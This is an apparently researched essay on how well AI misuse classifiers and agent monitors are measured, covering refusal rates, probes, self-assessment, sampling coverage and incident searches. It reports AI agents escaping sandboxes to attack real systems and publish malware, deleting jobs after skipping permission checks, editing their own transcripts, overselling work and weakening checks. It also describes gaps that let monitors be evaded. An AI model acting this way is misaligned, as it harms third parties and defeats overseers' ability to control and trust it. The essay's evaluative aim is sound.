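Anthropic measured the successor's refusal rate over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, but the 1% figure is the cost of running the system on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

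People could not have labelled a month of traffic by hand, so the false-refusal rate presumably assumes that ordinary users' queries are harmless. That is a reasonable approximation when attacks are rare, but any real attacks in the traffic would make the rate look slightly too high. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes a safety probe's false-positive rates on five public datasets of maths problems, programming tasks, science questions and the like as "apparent", because nobody had checked every item for safety.

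A bigger problem is that such datasets can be too easy. A school maths problem is easy to tell apart from a request for help with a weapon, but a toxicologist's question might look like one. Anthropic's figure is more informative because it comes from real traffic, which includes toxicologists' questions at their usual rate.

Even a false-refusal rate of 0.05% is high when attacks are rare. If 100 queries in a million were attacks and the system blocked them all, it would still refuse five harmless queries for every attack it blocked.

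Anthropic measured how many attacks its classifiers missed by staging jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It found that 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with the first generation of classifiers. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

In tests of the successor, human attackers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, which Anthropic expresses as 0.005 per thousand queries. This result is better evidence of how much work it takes to find a vulnerability. It isn't a miss rate, because many of the attempts might have failed without any classifier, and because anyone who learns about a vulnerability can use it for repeated attacks.

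Some jailbreaks that get through may make the model's answers worse, and so less useful to the attacker. Anthropic reports that certain jailbreaks reduced Claude's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered the score less, so developers cannot rely on this effect.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one. The simplest probe multiplies those numbers by a set of learned weights and averages the results over all *n* tokens:

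score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

Here *x* is a token's list of numbers and *w* is the list of weights. The probe flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

Averaging a probe's scores across all the tokens in a prompt works badly when the prompt is long. If an attacker hides 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 50,000, they make up only a thousandth of the tokens averaged. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring token, or the highest-scoring run of ten tokens, instead of the average.

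Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as graders, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tested a cascade that uses the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high and sends the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike in the simple cascade above, the probe can flag a prompt by itself. When the cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash, it made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. One version did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

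These results can't be directly compared with Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate because Kramár and colleagues combine false positives and misses into one weighted error score. False positives on prompts unrelated to cybersecurity count the most, probably because such prompts make up most of Gemini's traffic.

The test uses the dataset each prompt came from as a substitute for its true label. The harmless datasets include real user traffic with personal details removed and "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks. Hard negatives matter in cybersecurity because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The harmful datasets include ordinary attack requests, known jailbreaks, and attacks generated by an automated system.

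Kramár and colleagues made the test harder by including kinds of prompt absent from the probes' training data, such as long prompts and jailbreaks. But all the attacks were fixed in advance. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who keep adapting to the defence, so the error rates may not hold once people try to evade the probes.

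### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

In October 2026 Anthropic described another cheap grader in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Claude assesses the safety of each conversation immediately after it replies.

1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety.
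3. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

This takes little extra compute because the results of Claude's calculations about the conversation are still in memory. Claude needs to process only the instruction and write a short answer, whereas a separate grader would have to process the whole conversation from the start.

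Zhang and colleagues compared the self-assessments with those of a stronger classifier, a language model with written instructions about what to look for. On conversations with Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of those the classifier flagged and 94% of those the classifier rated high-priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

The 78% measures agreement between two graders, so self-assessment's sensitivity to harmful conversations could be higher or lower. If the classifier flags 1,000 conversations, 500 of them truly harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000. Those 780 could include anywhere from 280 to all 500 of the harmful ones, so self-assessment could catch 56% to 100% of the harmful conversations the classifier found.

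People could narrow that range by checking the 1,000 flags by hand. If they confirmed 500 as harmful, and self-assessment had flagged 450 of those, then self-assessment would have caught 90% of the confirmed cases. That would also be a fair estimate of its sensitivity to all harmful conversations if the two graders make mistakes independently.

Self-assessment and the classifier probably make correlated errors, because both are language models reading the same conversation. Suppose 40 of every 100 harmful conversations are so well disguised that both graders miss them. If self-assessment catches 54 of the other 60 and the classifier catches all 60, self-assessment will appear to have 90% sensitivity when measured against the classifier, but its true sensitivity is 54%.

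The false-positive rate has a similar problem if Zhang and colleagues also measured it against the classifier, because some of the "false" positives could be harmful conversations that the classifier missed. They report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so at least some of its extra flags have been worth reading.

At a 1% false-positive rate, a busy service would again have far more false flags than people could read. The priority score could make the list manageable. The 94% figure suggests that self-assessment misses fewer of the cases the classifier considers serious.

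Self-assessment has a weakness that a separate grader may not share. If a user has persuaded Claude that a harmful request is legitimate, the same persuasion may also sway Claude's assessment of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment in addition to Anthropic's other classifiers, which limits the damage. They also expect self-assessment to improve as Claude's models do.

### Tests of monitors for AI agents

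Monitors for AI agents look for misconduct by the agent, such as deleting files it was told to keep, and for misuse by the person instructing it. OpenAI monitors the agents its own staff use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several automated layers. Activation probes and a model that reviews transcripts come first, followed by an agent that investigates and then a further automated investigation. People respond to what the system finds.

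OpenAI tested three models as monitors on incidents it had already recorded. The best model rated 79.6% of them as urgent, and the other two rated 63.4% and 20.4%. The incidents were real, which is an advantage over staged attacks. A company using any of the three models could truthfully say that an AI monitor reads every transcript, even though the best model rated almost four times as many incidents urgent as the worst.

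An urgent rating is a stricter requirement than a flag. A monitor that gave an incident a lower rating may still have flagged it for later review, so the best model's sensitivity could be higher than 79.6%. The percentages also don't measure false alarms. A monitor that rated every transcript urgent would score 100% on this test, but reviewers would soon stop reading its alerts. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, says a flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions, which may turn out to be legitimate.

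The test also includes only incidents that OpenAI knows about. If an earlier monitor found most of them, a similar monitor should do well on the test, which leaves out the misconduct that both would miss. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. That test is less circular, but employees may notice only the obvious cases.

A company can search for its own incidents and still miss some. In 2026 Anthropic used an AI agent to search its records for cybersecurity incidents that its models had caused. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic identified these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. If Anthropic had tested a monitor on the first three incidents, the test would not have shown whether the monitor could detect the fourth.

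To avoid depending on known incidents, developers write synthetic attacks, transcripts in which an agent does something harmful. They know how many they wrote, so they can count how many the grader misses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, which includes evaluations of its offline monitors, the ones that read transcripts after the agent has acted.

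Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. This measures the sensitivity of only one stage, because later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks and the later filters kept 80% of those, reviewers would see only 72% of the attacks. Tests should therefore check whether each synthetic attack reaches the reviewers' list.

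Synthetic attacks may also be easier to detect than real ones. A model asked to write a transcript of an agent stealing data may produce an obvious theft, while a real agent might take a few records at a time during legitimate work. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one monitor on successful attacks generated in different ways and found that the miss rate varied widely with the method. A developer that happened to choose a method whose attacks were easy to spot would get an impressive result even if its monitor was no better than others.

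### Too few bad transcripts to measure sensitivity

Another way to test a grader is to have people read real transcripts and see how many of the bad ones it caught, but it is hard to find enough bad ones. The table shows how precisely a developer could measure a grader that caught 80% of the known bad transcripts, and how many random transcripts people would have to read, on average, to find those bad ones.

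| Bad transcripts found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Transcripts to read if 1% are bad | Transcripts to read if 0.01% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% to 97% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 | 61% to 92% | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues ran into the same measurement problem in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2026), with AI scanners they built to read transcripts of agents taking benchmark tests. The scanners looked for flaws in the tests instead of misconduct by the agents.

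The four kinds of flaw were an agent with access to the answer, broken tools, a task that was easy to pass by guessing, and instructions that did not explain what form the answer should take. People rated each transcript from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no evidence of a flaw, 1 meant inconclusive evidence, 2 meant a clear flaw that did not seem to affect the result, and 3 meant a flaw that did.

Real transcripts contained so few clear flaws that Mohl and colleagues had to alter tasks and prompts to introduce more while developing the scanners. The final test used only naturally occurring flaws, which made the results more realistic but left fewer positives to measure.

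People reviewed 742 transcripts for Mohl and colleagues' test of the scanners. The researchers used a stratified sample but still struggled to reach 100 verified positives, and their intervals for the scanners' performance were wide.

An invented example shows why a stratified sample doesn't solve the problem. A scanner reads 1,000 transcripts and flags 50. People read all 50 and confirm 30 flaws, then read 95 of the 950 unflagged transcripts and find two more. Each unflagged transcript they read represents ten, so the scanner probably missed about 20 flaws, and its sensitivity is about 60%. Counting only the flaws people found would overstate its sensitivity as 94% (30 of 32).

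Even that estimate depends on just two misses. The true number of missed flaws could easily be anywhere from 2 to 70, which puts the sensitivity between about 30% and 94%. To narrow that range, the reviewers would have to read more of the unflagged transcripts, where flaws are rare, because they have already read all the flagged ones.

Human labels also contain errors. Mohl and colleagues assumed that people would notice 80% of flaws and the scanners 50% when they calculated how many transcripts somebody would need to check to show that a benchmark's flaw rate was below 5%. If a reviewer with sensitivity *s* finds no flaws in *n* transcripts, the chance of that result at a 5% flaw rate is

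(1 − 0.05 × *s*)ⁿ

A perfect reviewer would need 59 clean transcripts to bring the upper limit on the flaw rate below 5%. Mohl and colleagues estimate that people would need about 75 and scanners 120. The scanner figure assumes that scanners catch 50% of flaws. If they caught only 20%, 120 clean transcripts would leave a flaw rate of up to 12% possible.

The reviewers worked without the scanners' verdicts during development but could see them in the final test. Seeing the verdicts probably improved the labels, because the scanners found some problems that people had found difficult or impossible to identify without help. But the labels were then not independent of the scanners. A reviewer might accept a plausible but wrong flag, or spend less time on a transcript that the scanner had passed. If the reviewer and the scanner both miss a flaw, the test counts the transcript as a correct pass.

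It would be better if one group of reviewers labeled the transcripts without seeing the scanner's verdicts, and a second group then saw the verdicts and settled the disagreements. That would take more of the reviewers' time, which was already scarce.

Although their error rates were uncertain, the scanners found verified problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people were unlikely to find by reading transcripts at random. But they missed other cases, and their performance varied substantially between benchmarks, kinds of flaw and models. A sensitivity measured on coding tasks may therefore be wrong for customer-service tasks.

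### Choosing a substitute for the truth

A monitor that catches 950 of 1,000 staged attacks has a confidence interval of about 94% to 96%. But that interval accounts only for chance, and real attacks may differ from staged ones in ways that more staged attacks would not reveal. Staged tests can therefore either overstate or understate how well a grader handles real misuse. Human attackers with 1,700 hours may find weaknesses that an ordinary user would not, so a grader might do worse against them than against most real misuse.

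Recorded incidents are most useful for testing a grader when somebody discovered them without its help, for example through a customer's complaint or an unexpected bill. Developers should report how they found each incident and give separate results for those found without the grader. They could also test whether the grader does worse on newer incidents than on those its designers already knew about.

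A stronger model can label far more transcripts than people can, and the transcripts can come from real traffic. Its labels are good for checking whether a cheap grader is much less accurate than an expensive one, but much less useful for deciding whether the expensive grader is good enough.

Human reviewers can make that decision, and a second grader can help them find cases to review. If self-assessment flags 500 conversations that the stronger classifier passed, reviewers can read all 500 and count the harmful ones, which the classifier missed. Reviewers can do the same with conversations that only the classifier flagged.

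The conversations that both graders passed are as hard to check as the unflagged transcripts in the earlier examples, because a random sample of them would rarely include a harmful one.

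## What AI companies' monitoring records show

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI described how they monitor the AI agents that work inside their companies, and Anthropic also reported two large searches of old transcripts. Unlike tests of a grader, these accounts show how much traffic the grader reads in normal use.

### How much Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic describes its internal monitoring in an appendix to its August *Risk Report*, which covers the period up to 15 July. Two Claude models read internal traffic after the fact. One sees only the replies, and the other sees both the prompts and the replies. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sets out how much each one read:

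| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with written-out reasoning, from common agent software | Reply only | All |
| Replies with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding-agent software | Prompt and reply | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% |
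| Everything else | Prompt and reply | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A tool call is an agent's request to do something, such as run a command or open a web page. The table has no traffic volumes, so readers can't work out what share of all internal traffic the monitors covered.

Even in the first row, "all" refers only to replies. Without the prompt, a monitor may not be able to determine what the agent was asked to do. Attackers exploited a similar blind spot in Anthropic's first classifiers.

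The second monitor samples only a quarter of the significant tool calls, but about half of the text from common agent software passes through it at some point. This is presumably because each new prompt repeats the earlier part of the run, so one sampled call can include much of the earlier text.

A long run is also more likely than a short one to include a sampled call. If the monitor picks 0.2% of calls at random, it has a 2% chance of reading at least one call from a run of ten, and a 63% chance for a run of 500. The sampled call might still come before the agent does anything wrong.

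Like any small random sample, the 0.2% is better for estimating how common misconduct is than for finding individual cases. If ten separate calls in that class were bad, the sample would have a 98% chance of missing all of them. The last class may not support an estimate, because the weighting that Karasan and Pinterest used requires a known chance of selection, and "inconsistently" suggests that nobody knows it.

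A second stage filters out false positives and sends about 50 runs a week to researchers at Anthropic. The researchers can estimate the system's precision from these runs, but not its sensitivity. If they used ten of the 50 weekly reviews on randomly chosen runs and found no bad runs in a year, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of runs were bad.

Anthropic has already had trouble keeping up with flags from another automated system, which reviews all the simulated environments it uses to train models. The models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks in these environments and earn rewards, and a faulty environment can teach a model to cheat. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than people could judge the flags and fix the faults. Some reviewers dismissed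 correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and put them back only after fixing them.

### What OpenAI can learn from a random 5%

In OpenAI's layered system, a model reviews whatever the activation probes flag and sends what it flags to the later stages. As of October 2026, OpenAI also gives that model a random 5% of what the probes don't flag.

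The random 5% makes it possible to estimate how much misconduct the probes miss. In the earlier cascade example, the first stage flagged 95 of the 100 bad transcripts in a million, along with 49,995 good ones. It cleared the other 949,910, including five bad ones. Adding a random 5% of the cleared transcripts, about 47,500, would almost double the reviewer's work.

There is a 77% chance that none of the five misses would be in the sample. If the reviewer found nothing, the developer could be 95% confident that the probes had missed no more than 58 bad transcripts. The probes' sensitivity would then be at least 62%, a fairly weak guarantee for 47,500 extra reviews.

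The estimate improves if the developer combines several months. Over a year at the same rates, the probes would catch 1,140 bad transcripts and miss 60. About three of the misses would be in the sample, each representing 20, so the developer would typically estimate the probes' sensitivity to be between 90% and 100%.

These figures assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the sampled transcripts, it would raise 475 false alarms in a month, and weighting each by 20 would add 9,500 false misses to the estimate. The later stages therefore need to confirm a flag before anyone counts it. Misconduct that the reviewer also overlooks is a larger problem. If it caught only half of the sampled misses, the estimate would be half what it should be, and nothing in the sample would show this. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, which could help if the audits include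 transcripts that the reviewer cleared.

OpenAI's sample has a different purpose from Anthropic's 0.2% sample because OpenAI's probes have already checked the other 95%, while Anthropic's monitor checks nothing else in that class.

Neither sample can reveal misconduct in traffic that never enters the system. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

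### Two searches for cybersecurity incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it reported its findings nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

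Anthropic was testing Claude's hacking skills on fictional targets in environments that an outside partner had built. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In three incidents, Claude models attacked real organisations. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users install packages, and 15 systems installed it.

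Anthropic published a fuller assessment on 9 September. It had left the first search to an AI agent so it could publish quickly. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed the fourth incident. The missed transcripts came from tests that also had internet access, so they belonged in the population.

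Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to hacking, from reinforcement learning environments, and from agents that other agents had started. The first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

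Finding all four incidents is a useful check on the search, but four is a small number. A search with 47% sensitivity would still find all four about 5% of the time. The check is also somewhat circular, because Anthropic knew about the incidents when it designed the search.

Even so, the result is fairly strong evidence that these records contain few other incidents of the same kind. If the search had a sensitivity of 47% and its misses were independent, it would have had only about a 4% chance of missing all of five additional incidents. The earlier search of 141,000 could not support a similar claim about Anthropic's tests as a whole, because it left out some relevant transcripts.

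The search would be less reliable for other kinds of misconduct. An agent that sabotaged code without using the internet might leave nothing for the first stage to find. In the second stage, Claude could also accept another Claude model's excuses. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and when Anthropic tried some new monitors on that transcript, the monitors accepted this reasoning and concluded that nobody was at risk. The second stage did find that incident, but it may have accepted similar excuses elsewhere.

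A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several other, less serious kinds of behaviour. For example, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal effects.

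Finding a transcript is also easier than judging it. In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Anthropic then studied the incidents more closely, partly by rerunning the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a reviewer with 50 runs to read in a week could easily make the same mistake.

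### Whether the incidents were in the 0.2% class

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's own account, in a post of 31 August, is less specific and does not give the sampling rate. Anthropic said that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

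The 0.2% figure is therefore plausible for the tests Anthropic ran, but it depends on the commentary. It seems less likely to apply to another incident that contributed to the higher rating, because AISI ran that test itself and deliberately gave the models internet access.

It also matters whether the 0.2% refers to whole runs or individual calls. The four incidents involved seven runs. If the monitor sampled whole runs, there was a 98.6% chance that it read none of the seven. If it sampled individual calls, and each run had 500, it almost certainly read part of at least one. In that case the monitor, or somebody who saw its flag, failed to recognise the problem, and reading more traffic might not have been enough.

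### Rescanning 133 million contractor exchanges

Anthropic began its other large search after a fault in its safeguards. The company pays outside vendors to have people talk with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

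A setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use turned off the blocking and stopped the system from recording flags. The missing flags made the lack of blocking much harder to notice, because a log with no flags looks the same whether the traffic is harmless or the grader is off.

Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could run a new grader over them. It used Claude Sonnet 5, with instructions to look for harmful biological content in everything the people had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk:

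| Source | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 |
| Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 in the last group and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained information with both harmless and harmful uses.

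Reading all 62 was a good use of limited review time, because an innocent reason for the flag was least obvious in that group. The sample of 30 is much weaker evidence, because even if staff found nothing wrong in it, as many as 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts could still be real misuse at 95% confidence. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026, someone who wanted to build a weapon could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Reviewers might then find it very difficult to distinguish a real attempt from a pretend one using only the transcript.

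With so few flags, the scan may also have missed many real cases. If Sonnet 5 had wrongly flagged 1% of the exchanges, there would have been about 1.3 million false flags. The scan produced only 1,197 flags in total, so the grader's false-positive rate must have been extremely low, and graders that strict often miss more real cases. Anthropic could check this by comparing the flags with the red-teaming records. For example, if red-teamers had noted 500 conversations in which they got harmful biological answers, and the scan had flagged 350 of them, its sensitivity to such conversations would be about 70%.

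Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. It reasons that making real progress towards a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained help. But one person could spread weeks of questions over many short conversations, and a grader that reads each conversation separately might flag none of them.

Anthropic has caught several attacks from compromised accounts only by looking across many requests. It therefore plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who want nothing retained. A developer that deletes transcripts immediately cannot connect them later or search them with a better grader.

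### Misconduct in ordinary coding sessions

Most of Anthropic's searches were for rare disasters. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce instead looked for misconduct that might be common enough to measure. It used an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, to grade about 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

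The judge checked for two kinds of behaviour. "Overselling" meant giving the user a false picture of the work when the agent had an accurate one available. "Monitor evasion" meant weakening checks on the agent's work without permission. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
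|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask a user for decisions about a project, but the tool for asking was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice each time and saved the list as the user's decisions. The user later asked where the answers had come from.

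To check the judge, Transluce ran the grading instructions on 100 random sessions, read some that the judge called severe, and rewrote the instructions. It also compared the judge's verdicts with a small set of sessions labelled by people. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then reviewed every severe verdict by making the best case that the behaviour was absent and deciding whether the verdict should stand. People read the cases where the two models disagreed.

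Most of this work targeted false positives. The second model saw only the severe verdicts, so it could only lower the rate. At the SWE-chat rates, a hundred random sessions would contain about two severe cases of each behaviour, which is too few to measure how many the judge misses. If people read 500 of the SWE-chat sessions without a severe flag for monitor evasion and found no severe cases, they could be 95% confident that the judge had missed no more than about 30 in total. The judge flagged about 95, so its sensitivity would be at least three quarters.

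Transluce's own sessions provide some unplanned evidence about false positives. The judge flagged at most one of 3,671 sessions for severe monitor evasion, so its false-positive rate on that traffic is probably below 0.13%. At the same rate, no more than about six of the 95 flags in SWE-chat would be false. But SWE-chat may contain many more innocent sessions that look suspicious, which would make the rate there higher.

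The large difference between the two sources also makes it risky to apply the 2% figure to coding agents in general. Transluce's staff may supervise their agents more closely, or give them different work. Transluce warns against using the results to compare models, because each model worked on different sessions, which were not randomly assigned.

### Failures in traffic that no grader read

In several cases in 2026, including the contractors' conversations, no grader was running, so the grader's accuracy made no difference. In another of these cases, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use, and its offline monitors did not cover it. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of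 jobs running on the computers.

Anthropic learned about these agents because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record of what the agent did. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitors still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers, and there were simple ways to disable them.

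OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face followed a similar pattern. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Henry concludes that the incident is not evidence that such monitoring fails.

OpenAI made that claim about a system it could improve after learning what had happened, so the claim is weaker evidence than an alert at the time would have been. The agents had also looked into how to edit their own transcripts, and outside investigators found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. A monitor that reads every transcript can still miss something if the agent has changed the transcript first.

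Companies are less likely to publish a long report about misconduct that a monitor stopped early, so published failures probably overstate the share of misconduct that monitoring does not cover. They are still useful evidence of what a lack of alerts means. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal severe misbehaviour. He points out that Claude had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and that Anthropic did not notice until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

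Anthropic said that finding the gap in the contractors' traffic made it more likely that other similar problems existed. By the end of August it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

A developer can find such gaps by comparing its logs with a count that does not depend on the logging settings, such as the number of tokens its servers process. It can also send a harmless test message through each type of traffic once a day and check that the message is flagged, as it always should be. If Anthropic had done this on its contractors' platforms, the missing flag could have revealed the fault on the first day instead of after eleven months.

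## What outside reviewers can verify

People outside a company cannot send test messages through its internal systems or count the tokens its servers process, so they mostly rely on what it publishes. If a company says it monitors all its AI traffic, outsiders learn only its coverage, meaning the share of traffic it monitors. Coverage limits how much misconduct the company can catch, because a monitor that reads a random 5% of transcripts will catch at most about 5% of the bad ones. Full coverage raises that limit to 100%, but the share the company catches could be anywhere below that.

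According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from a research group on AI governance, outsiders could not assess how well offline monitoring worked at Anthropic or OpenAI from what the two companies had made public. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject. It found gaps in both companies' tests, because Anthropic's stopped before human review and OpenAI's relied on cases that employees had already noticed. GovAI makes five recommendations to companies:

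1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of use.
2. Report the share of staged attacks that reach human reviewers.
3. Report the share of those that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make the staged attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

The first three figures matter because an attack has to get through every stage before anyone acts on it. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 attacks, spread evenly across a company's traffic. (The figures are invented.)

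| Stage | Share that gets through | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 810 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 80% | 648 |
| A reviewer recognises the attack and escalates it | 75% | 486 |

This company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of staged attacks, but the whole pipeline catches only 49% of attacks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75). If agents knew which traffic the monitor skips and attacked only there, the pipeline would catch none.

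Companies could report the share of staged attacks they catch within an hour, a day and a week. An average detection time would be misleading because it leaves out the attacks that nobody detects.

Both companies have published some of what GovAI recommends. Anthropic's coverage figures for each type of traffic nearly meet the first recommendation, and OpenAI's statement about its reinforcement learning runs and evaluations meets part of it. OpenAI's test on recorded incidents partly addresses the fifth recommendation because the incidents were real, but the test doesn't show how many of them would have reached a person.

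Detection times are available for a few known incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates one of them to January, about seven months before the company found it. Such times cannot replace a test with staged attacks, which would also count the attacks the company never noticed.

### Apollo Research's claims about monitoring

Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this approach to monitors through six claims, the first three of which are about coverage, capability and trust.

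The coverage claim is that monitors run in every setting where the company uses AI internally. One unmonitored setting would disprove it. To support it, evaluators would need a list of sessions from a source other than the monitoring system, such as server records. If they drew 300 sessions at random from those records and found a monitor's verdict for every one, they could be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the recorded sessions went unmonitored. They would still have to look for computers missing from the records.

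The capability claim is that monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment", in which an AI runs on the company's systems outside the company's control. Evaluators could run staged attacks through the live pipeline without warning the reviewers, who might otherwise read more carefully than usual. If the reviewers escalated all 60 of 60 staged attacks, the evaluators could be 95% confident that the pipeline missed no more than about 5% of attacks of that kind. A rogue AI may avoid creating a transcript, so some staged attacks should try to avoid creating one too.

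The third claim is that the monitors are trusted. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and such a monitor might share the agent's aims or blind spots. Evaluators could give the same transcripts to a monitor built on another company's model and compare what each one misses. Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated, and a comparison might show whether other models would accept it too. It would not show whether a monitor was deliberately protecting the agent or had made a mistake. A monitor that recognised the test might also behave better than usual.

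monika_j and Hobbhahn also want to know whether the developer would disclose an incident appropriately. Evaluators could check this by comparing the company's internal list of escalated cases with what it has published. The proposal leaves out sandboxes and other ways to limit the damage an agent can do.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

Some outside reviews have involved much less access than these tests require. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* that covers misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend), including the appendix on internal monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

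Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence and point out missing arguments, but they cannot check its figures against the logs. For example, if a report stated that a monitor had checked every reply from a piece of software, they could not tell whether it had missed any.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions. METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

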